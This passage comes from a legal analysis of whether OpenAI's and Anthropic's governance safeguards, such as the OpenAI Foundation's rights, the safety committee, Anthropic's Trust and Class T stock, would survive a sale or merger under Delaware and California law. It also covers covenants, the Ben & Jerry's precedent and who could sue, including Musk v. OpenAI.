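*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article about mission-driven subsidiaries, describes such subsidiaries as exposed to an "unchecked parent corporation". It proposes that a parent owe something like a fiduciary duty to a benefit corporation it wholly owns. Without such a rule, public benefit status would do little to restrain a new owner of OpenAI or Anthropic.

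### Who is bound by OpenAI's promises

The agreement that the California Attorney General signed may not bind OpenAI Group. It defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", which seems to include OpenAI Group, but the same sentence names only the nonprofit and the Attorney General as parties, and paragraph 23 limits the agreement's terms to the parties. The lawyer who signed for OpenAI worked for a subsidiary but signed on behalf of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. OpenAI filed OpenAI Group's charter on 28 October 2025, a day after the date on the agreement, so the company may not yet have existed in its present form.

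OpenAI Group therefore probably has no duties of its own under the agreement, so section 259 would have none to pass on. The Foundation has promised that its subsidiary will behave in certain ways. California could argue that OpenAI Group accepted those promises by going ahead with a restructuring that depended on them. If a court agreed, the promises would bind the surviving corporation in a merger, but not a buyer of assets. No clause in the agreement expressly binds successors.

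Some commitments would end by their own terms. The Foundation's power to appoint directors and its six consent rights last only while it holds Class N stock. The duty to reduce risks to teenagers applies to "OpenAI", meaning the Foundation and its subsidiaries. If the Foundation gave up that stock, OpenAI Group would probably no longer be a subsidiary, because the Foundation would own less than a quarter of OpenAI Group's ordinary shares. The duty would then still apply to the Foundation, which runs no chatbot, but not to OpenAI Group.

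Other commitments have no such limit. Paragraph 17 requires "the PBC" to publish annual reports on its mission, and the agreement as a whole ends only if both sides agree in writing. Read literally, these terms would leave the Foundation promising reports from a company it no longer controlled. That gives the Foundation a reason to make a buyer take over the commitments, or to ask the state to release it from them before the sale closes. OpenAI could answer that the agreement allows for a change of control after 21 days' notice, so both sides must have expected these duties to end with the Foundation's control.

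The OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival would be even easier to drop. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise does not legally bind OpenAI Group because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### The safety committee and the support agreement

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so it would still exist after a sale. Its approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and by default that contract would survive a merger. In theory, the committee could still halt a model's release even if Microsoft or Google owned OpenAI.

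A buyer would have a good argument against this. The California agreement quotes a September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee authority over safety at "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". The Corporation is the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group would no longer be its controlled affiliate after a sale. The approval contract is not public. It may address this problem, or it may end when the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

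The buyer would probably ask the Foundation to cancel the contract as a condition of the purchase, rather than leave the question to a court. The Foundation must send the Attorney General any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent.

The support agreement would be harder for a buyer to escape. It requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation free access to the research, models, tools and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. No one can terminate the agreement without the Foundation's written consent, and the California agreement does not make this protection depend on Class N stock.

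If the Foundation wanted to test a new OpenAI model for dangerous capabilities a year after a merger, it could demand access and help from OpenAI's engineers, but it could not stop the release. Any arrangement would also have to preserve the value of the intellectual property. OpenAI's obligation to help concerns its own technology, so it might not extend to a model that the buyer developed in another subsidiary. After an asset sale, the Foundation would still have a right to free help from the company that sold the assets, but that company would have nothing left to share.

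The support agreement may be most useful as a bargaining chip. A buyer would not want a charity to have free use of its best researchers, so the Foundation could offer to end the agreement in return for a stronger promise, such as outside testing before every major release.

### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's claim to its share of the sale price is more secure than any of its powers. According to OpenAI, all stockholders now own the same type of stock, which "participates proportionally", so no investor should have a right to be paid first. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22.3% stake would bring the Foundation about $279 billion.

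In a merger, the buyer would pay the Foundation directly. In an asset sale, the money would go to OpenAI Group, which would have to pay or set aside money for its debts and taxes before distributing the rest. The Foundation would still appoint the directors who decided when to distribute it.

Its warrant is less certain because it depends on OpenAI Group's share price, and a company with one owner has no market price for its shares. Unless the warrant's terms provide for a sale, the buyer could claim that the price condition can never be met.

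The proceeds of a sale would remain charitable property, and the Foundation would have to spend them on its mission under the supervision of the attorneys general. That duty would not apply to the business it had sold.

### Could a buyer end Anthropic's Trust?

Anthropic's main safeguards are in its charter and its stock, so a buyer could remove most of them at closing. The merger agreement could replace the charter with one that has no public benefit purpose. It could also cancel the Class T share for little or no payment to the Trust, because the share has no economic rights.

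KSL reports that the charter's public benefit provisions bind Anthropic's directors no matter who holds the Class T stock. This would help if the stock ended up with the wrong holder and the charter stayed the same, but a sole owner could delete the provisions.

Even if the Trust's Class T stock is perpetual, as AI Lab Watch read the 2024 charter, it would end if Anthropic merged directly into a software company, because the corporation that issued it would no longer exist. The trustees' contract with Anthropic might survive, including their right to request information, but they could no longer use that information to elect directors.

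A friendly buyer could agree to leave the Class T share in place. If Anthropic survived the merger as the buyer's subsidiary, the buyer would acquire every other share, but the Trust would still elect most of Anthropic's directors, so the buyer would not control the board.

This arrangement would have a serious gap. Under section 253, a parent that owns 90% of each class entitled to vote on the merger can absorb its subsidiary without a stockholder vote. If Class T stock has no vote on mergers, as NDTV Profit's account suggests, the buyer would own all the stock that counts toward that threshold. It could absorb Anthropic the next day and eliminate the Trust's share without the approval of Anthropic's board.

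Anthropic could close the gap by giving Class T a separate vote on any merger. The buyer could not then use section 253, because it would own no shares in one of the classes entitled to vote on the merger.

### How a seller could bind a buyer

A merger agreement can include binding promises, called covenants, that last beyond closing. A buyer might promise to keep the public benefit purpose for ten years, to let outsiders test each model before release, or to keep the models inside one subsidiary.

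The merger agreement would need to name an enforcer for the promise, such as the Foundation or the Trust, and make sure it could pay its lawyers. After closing, the target will not sue because the buyer owns it, and the old stockholders have little reason to sue because they have been paid. Merger agreements also usually bar non-parties from enforcing most of their terms. Since 2024, section 261 has let merger agreements appoint a representative to enforce stockholders' rights after closing, but parties use such representatives mainly in disputes about money.

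Ordinary damages would be a poor remedy, because the Foundation loses no money when a buyer skips a safety test. The parties could instead agree on a fixed payment. Suppose a buyer of Anthropic promised to pay $1 billion if it released a model before an outside review was complete. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if an early release added 10% to one quarter's revenue, the buyer would take in about $1.7 billion and might still profit from breaking its promise. A much larger payment would deter it better, but courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the expected loss. An injunction stopping the release would be more useful, provided the enforcer learned of the plan in time.

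The seller could also keep something the buyer needs. For example, the Foundation could acquire the rights to OpenAI's existing models before the sale and license them to the buyer, on condition that the Foundation's safety committee approved each release. If the buyer broke the condition, the licence would end. This would work well at first but lose force once the buyer had trained better models of its own, unless the licence also covered those.

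A state could offer not to challenge a sale of OpenAI if the buyer signs its own agreement with the state, including a clause that binds successors. That would avoid the doubts about whom the 2025 agreement binds. The new agreement should also cover a resale, because a promise made only by the first buyer may not bind the second.

Strong covenants would lower the sale price. If a lasting veto over releases cut an offer of $1.25 trillion by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $28 billion and the other stockholders about $97 billion. The Foundation could justify its loss by its mission, but the other stockholders would probably object to theirs. The PBC rules still give OpenAI Group's directors room to accept the lower offer.

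### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's is the closest precedent for such covenants. Fried and Reiter use the merger and shareholders agreements of 2000 to describe how it worked. Unilever became the only stockholder and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. Ben & Jerry's kept a board of 11, including nine independent directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove.

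Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever promised not to keep the board from fulfilling its obligations, and the merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches.

The arrangement lasted two decades without an open conflict. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 after the directors objected. Unilever had to continue the company's charitable contributions for at least ten years, and Ben & Jerry's was still giving its foundation about $5 million a year in 2025.

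In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of the Israeli company that made and sold its ice cream. The licensee also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and the directors considered those sales contrary to the company's values. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The next year, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

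Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, after which prominent safety researchers left to start competing ventures. In their view, this happens because such guardians answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well.

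The evidence for harm to Unilever's investors is mixed. Gioino reports that the company's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. But Unilever's failed bid for GSK's consumer health business also hurt its shares in January 2022, so the boycott can't account for the whole loss. Fried and Reiter's argument rests on only three companies, and they disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

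The case also suggests that the directors failed partly because they had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the assets it needed to get around the refusal. A safety committee with a contractual veto would be in a similar position if the buyer ran the laboratory and could move its work elsewhere.

The wording of Ben & Jerry's mission caused trouble too. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's "historical social mission", which covered things like sustainable farming, and that it conflicted with a requirement to be nonpartisan. A buyer of OpenAI could likewise disagree with the Foundation about what "safe" means. A covenant with precise tests would leave less to argue about, but it could soon be out of date.

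### Fried and Reiter's view of Anthropic

Fried and Reiter favour Anthropic's design because investors can remove the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". They think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They accept that trustees who fear removal are more likely to do too little for the mission. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, because competitors would take the profitable opportunities that those companies gave up. If that is right, a safety covenant that binds only the buyer of OpenAI might achieve little, because other laboratories could still do what it forbids.

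Fried and Reiter's paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic changed its rules for the listing. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. If outside investors can no longer overrule it, Fried and Reiter have lost much of their reason for recommending the design to them.

A kill switch that depends on stockholder votes would also make it hard for a seller to ensure that the Trust outlasted a sale. Under the earlier rules that AI Lab Watch published, holders of 85% of the voting power could approve changes to the Trust's powers. A buyer that acquired every share except the Trust's would have had all of those votes. Changing the charter would also have required approval from 75% of the board, so directors elected by the Trust could have resisted for a time. The Trust Agreement may have had no such protection. To make the Trust binding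 on a buyer under the new rules, Anthropic would have to cancel the founders' and employees' override before closing, or give it to someone the buyer did not control.

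## Who could go to court to stop a sale?

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust could probably stop a sale in court if the company had ignored their rights. No other private plaintiff has a strong case for stopping a sale on the grounds that it would harm the mission. A buyer can cancel most of the safeguards at closing, so any plaintiff would have to act before then.

| Possible plaintiff | Claim | Likely court | Chance of stopping a sale |
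| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stockholder with a large enough stake | The directors failed to balance the mission against profit | Delaware Court of Chancery | Low |
| Any stockholder | A controlling holder received a special benefit | Delaware Court of Chancery | Moderate, but money can usually settle it |
| The Foundation | OpenAI Group acted without its approval | Delaware Court of Chancery | High |
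| A Foundation director who voted no | The other directors betrayed the charity | California or Delaware courts | Uncertain |
| The Trust | Anthropic ignored its Class T rights | Delaware Court of Chancery | High if the breach is clear |
| Anthropic, or a group of its stockholders | The trustees broke the Trust Agreement | Probably the Court of Chancery | Low |
| A donor to OpenAI | OpenAI broke its charitable promises | Federal or state court in California | Low |
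| The public | None | None | None |

### Stockholders who object on mission grounds

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing in their balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a listed company, shares with a market value of $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs can combine their holdings, and the section does not exclude nonvoting shares.

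Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which valued the outstanding stock at about $1.27 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that price, a 2% stake would have cost about $25.4 billion. The $2 million alternative would have required 20,583 shares, or about 0.00016% of the company. At the record price two weeks later, 16,370 shares would have been enough.

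OpenAI is still private, so a plaintiff there needs the full 2%, worth about $25 billion at the November valuation. The Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank each hold enough, but most other investors would have to sue together. If OpenAI lists in 2027, the threshold will fall to $2 million of stock.

An advocacy group could therefore gain the right to sue at Anthropic by buying stock for about the price of a house in San Francisco. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the board made the disputed decision, so the group would have to buy before then. A merger that pays off the stockholders also normally ends such a suit, because the plaintiff no longer owns any shares.

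A suit would be easier to bring than to win. The directors could invoke the safe harbour for informed and disinterested decisions. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but its board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic's filing left the company similar freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

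Most stockholders would also lose money if they succeeded in stopping a sale. A 30% premium would give the holder of a $2 million stake an extra $600,000, which would disappear if the judge blocked the deal. People who sue over a high offer usually want the sale to go through. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's price. Twitter's board sued in July 2022 to make Musk complete the purchase after he tried to withdraw.

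A few stockholders might sue for reasons other than price. Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, and a charity that worries about AI risk might care more about the buyer than the price. Google might sue to stop Microsoft from buying Anthropic. Its nonvoting stake is far above the threshold for suing, though a judge would probably doubt that it was suing to protect the mission.

### The Foundation and its directors

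If OpenAI Group signed a merger agreement without the Foundation's written approval, the Foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to block the deal. It would need to prove only that the charter required its approval, not that the merger harmed the mission. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a comparable veto in the Stream TV case.

The Foundation would rarely need to sue, because it can replace OpenAI Group's directors. A lawsuit is more likely if the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what the approval right covers, such as whether a broad licence counts as a sale of material assets.

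A Foundation director who opposed a sale that the majority supported would have a harder time. Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, for example, would have to sue their own colleagues. California has allowed such suits at some charities. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), its Supreme Court let minority trustees of a medical college sue the majority over a plan to change the college's purpose. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who loses her seat can continue her suit, so the majority can't end the case by voting her out.

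Delaware law is less favourable to a dissenting director. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a company's behalf. That case concerned a business, but OpenAI would probably argue that the same rule covers the Foundation, because courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes within a board. The director could answer that California's charity law protects charitable assets held in California. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

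### The Trust and its trustees

The Trust could sue if Anthropic ignored its power over directors. Suppose the trustees replace two directors the day before a merger vote, and the company refuses to recognise the new ones. Section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat. The court handles such cases quickly and can stop the board from taking major decisions in the meantime.

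If Anthropic had respected all those rights, the trustees would have to argue that the directors had struck the wrong balance, and the Trust owns too little stock to bring that claim alone under section 367. The Trust holds a single Class T share with no economic rights, so it has far less than 2% of the stock and nothing close to $2 million in market value. The trustees can't buy more stock themselves, because they must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They would need another stockholder, perhaps a charity, to join the suit.

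Anthropic explained in 2023 that PBC status alone "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". It created the Trust to supply that accountability, which the Trust can do by replacing directors. Oddly, given that purpose, the Trust can't enforce the balancing duty in court on its own.

Someone may also need to hold the trustees to their duties. A trust set up for a purpose, rather than for particular people, has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its terms normally name someone else who can. The Trust Agreement reportedly gives that right to Anthropic and to certain groups of its stockholders. It is unconfirmed how much stock those groups need, or whether the listing changed the rule.

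Neither Anthropic nor its stockholders would be likely to sue trustees for allowing a friendly merger, because Anthropic would have agreed to the deal and the stockholders would receive the premium. The stockholders would have more reason to sue trustees who blocked a sale, because the Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests. Trustees who had considered the price carefully should win that case, but the threat of a lawsuit might discourage them from resisting a very high offer.

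### When a controlling holder gets something extra

Delaware courts normally defer to disinterested directors who approve a sale. Courts examine the sale more closely if a controlling stockholder receives something other stockholders do not, because the controlling stockholder may have accepted a worse deal for the others in return. The defendants may then have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

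The 2025 amendments to section 144 made this test easier to avoid. To avoid it, a going-private deal still needs approval from both a committee and the disinterested stockholders. Any other deal now needs only one of these approvals, whereas the courts had required both, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The decision was unanimous. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) describes the two constitutional objections the court rejected: that the amendments took away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and that they eliminated claims stockholders already had. Anyone who challenges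 a sale of OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore do so under the new rules.

Suppose a buyer offers $1.25 trillion for OpenAI Group and pays the Foundation another $20 billion to end the support agreement, which gives the Foundation free access to OpenAI's research and staff. If the buyer had spread that $20 billion over all the shares, the other stockholders would have received about $15.5 billion of it. They could sue, claiming that the Foundation had used its control to divert money from them.

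OpenAI Group would struggle to form an independent committee, because all nine of its directors also sit on the Foundation's board. Section 144 of the Delaware Code requires a committee to have at least two directors with no material interest in the deal and no relationship with an interested party that would be expected to impair their judgment. The company could appoint new directors or ask the disinterested stockholders to approve the sale. If it did neither, it would have to prove that the deal was fair.

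A suit like this could delay a sale, but the plaintiffs would want money, and the buyer could settle by paying them. The suit could even work against the mission, because investors would have more to complain about if the Foundation accepted a lower price in exchange for a safety promise than if it took the most cash from a careless buyer.

Even after a deal is approved under section 144, plaintiffs can ask a court to stop it if it broke the company's charter or violated an agreement with a government authority "to which the corporation is a party or subject". An investor might cite the California agreement, but OpenAI Group probably isn't a party to it. The section also preserves only existing rights to sue.

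### Does the law fit a controller with no financial stake?

Section 144 defines a controlling stockholder by votes and power over the board, so a holder with no economic rights can qualify. A holder qualifies if it controls most of the votes for directors or has a right to choose most of the board. A holder with at least a third of the votes can also qualify if it has the practical power of a majority holder and manages the business.

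The Foundation clearly meets this definition through its Class N stock. Founder LLC appears to meet it too, because its Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote for the directors the Trust doesn't choose.

The Trust is a closer case. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorised board, but the company could argue that the trustees freely choose only three of the seven, because of the shared seat. That would be awkward to argue, because Anthropic's controlled-company status rests on the Trust's power over the board, according to Reuters. Nasdaq's test for that status is separate from Delaware's, but a judge would notice the inconsistency.

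Even if the Trust is a controlling stockholder, the special rules apply only to a deal between the Trust and the company, or to one that gives the Trust "a financial or other benefit" not shared with stockholders generally. In a simple cash merger with an outside buyer, the Trust would receive nothing, so the rules would not apply.

The case would be harder if the buyer agreed to keep the Class T share in place. A stockholder could call that an "other benefit" and argue that the buyer would have paid more without it. The trustees could answer that they gained nothing personally and that the promise served a purpose written into Anthropic's charter. That seems a good answer, but "other benefit" must cover something besides money, and the question is untested.

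The law applies more easily to the founders. They own ordinary shares, so a low price would hurt them too, but a buyer could offer them familiar kinds of special benefit, such as jobs, continued control or a payment for the Class F share.

Anthropic could form a committee more easily than OpenAI. Section 144 presumes that a listed company's directors are disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's independence tests, unless the plaintiff has "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. OpenAI will not have that presumption until it lists.

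### Musk's case against OpenAI

The main test of whether a donor can enforce OpenAI's mission is *Musk v. OpenAI*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Musk gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. Three claims reached trial:

- OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the purposes for which he gave the money.
- OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves at his expense.
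- Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

Musk asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it.

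Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the remaining claim. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

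Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unconfirmed whether he has. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The case was decided on timing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether a donor's gift creates a trust that the donor can enforce, or whether a court would undo a restructuring this large.

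A donor who challenged a future sale would have less trouble with timing, because the sale would be a new event and the donor could sue at once, but the other defences would remain. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and few donors can produce a written promise that the charity will never sell. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, which had created value for the nonprofit. Defendants could make the same point about a sale that brought the Foundation $279 billion.

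### Could the public sue?

SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* compares OpenAI to Hershey, the chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust for a school. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the school's alumni association had no standing to enforce that trust. OpenAI's mission names no beneficiary more specific than all of humanity, so an ordinary ChatGPT user would have an even weaker claim than the school's graduates and could only ask an attorney general to act.

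Claude users probably can't count on a state to challenge a sale. Anthropic is not a charity, and the Trust's purpose includes stockholders' profits, so a state would have trouble supervising either as a charity. If Anthropic's founders, trustees and directors all agreed to a sale, a member of the public would have to buy shares before challenging it on mission grounds.
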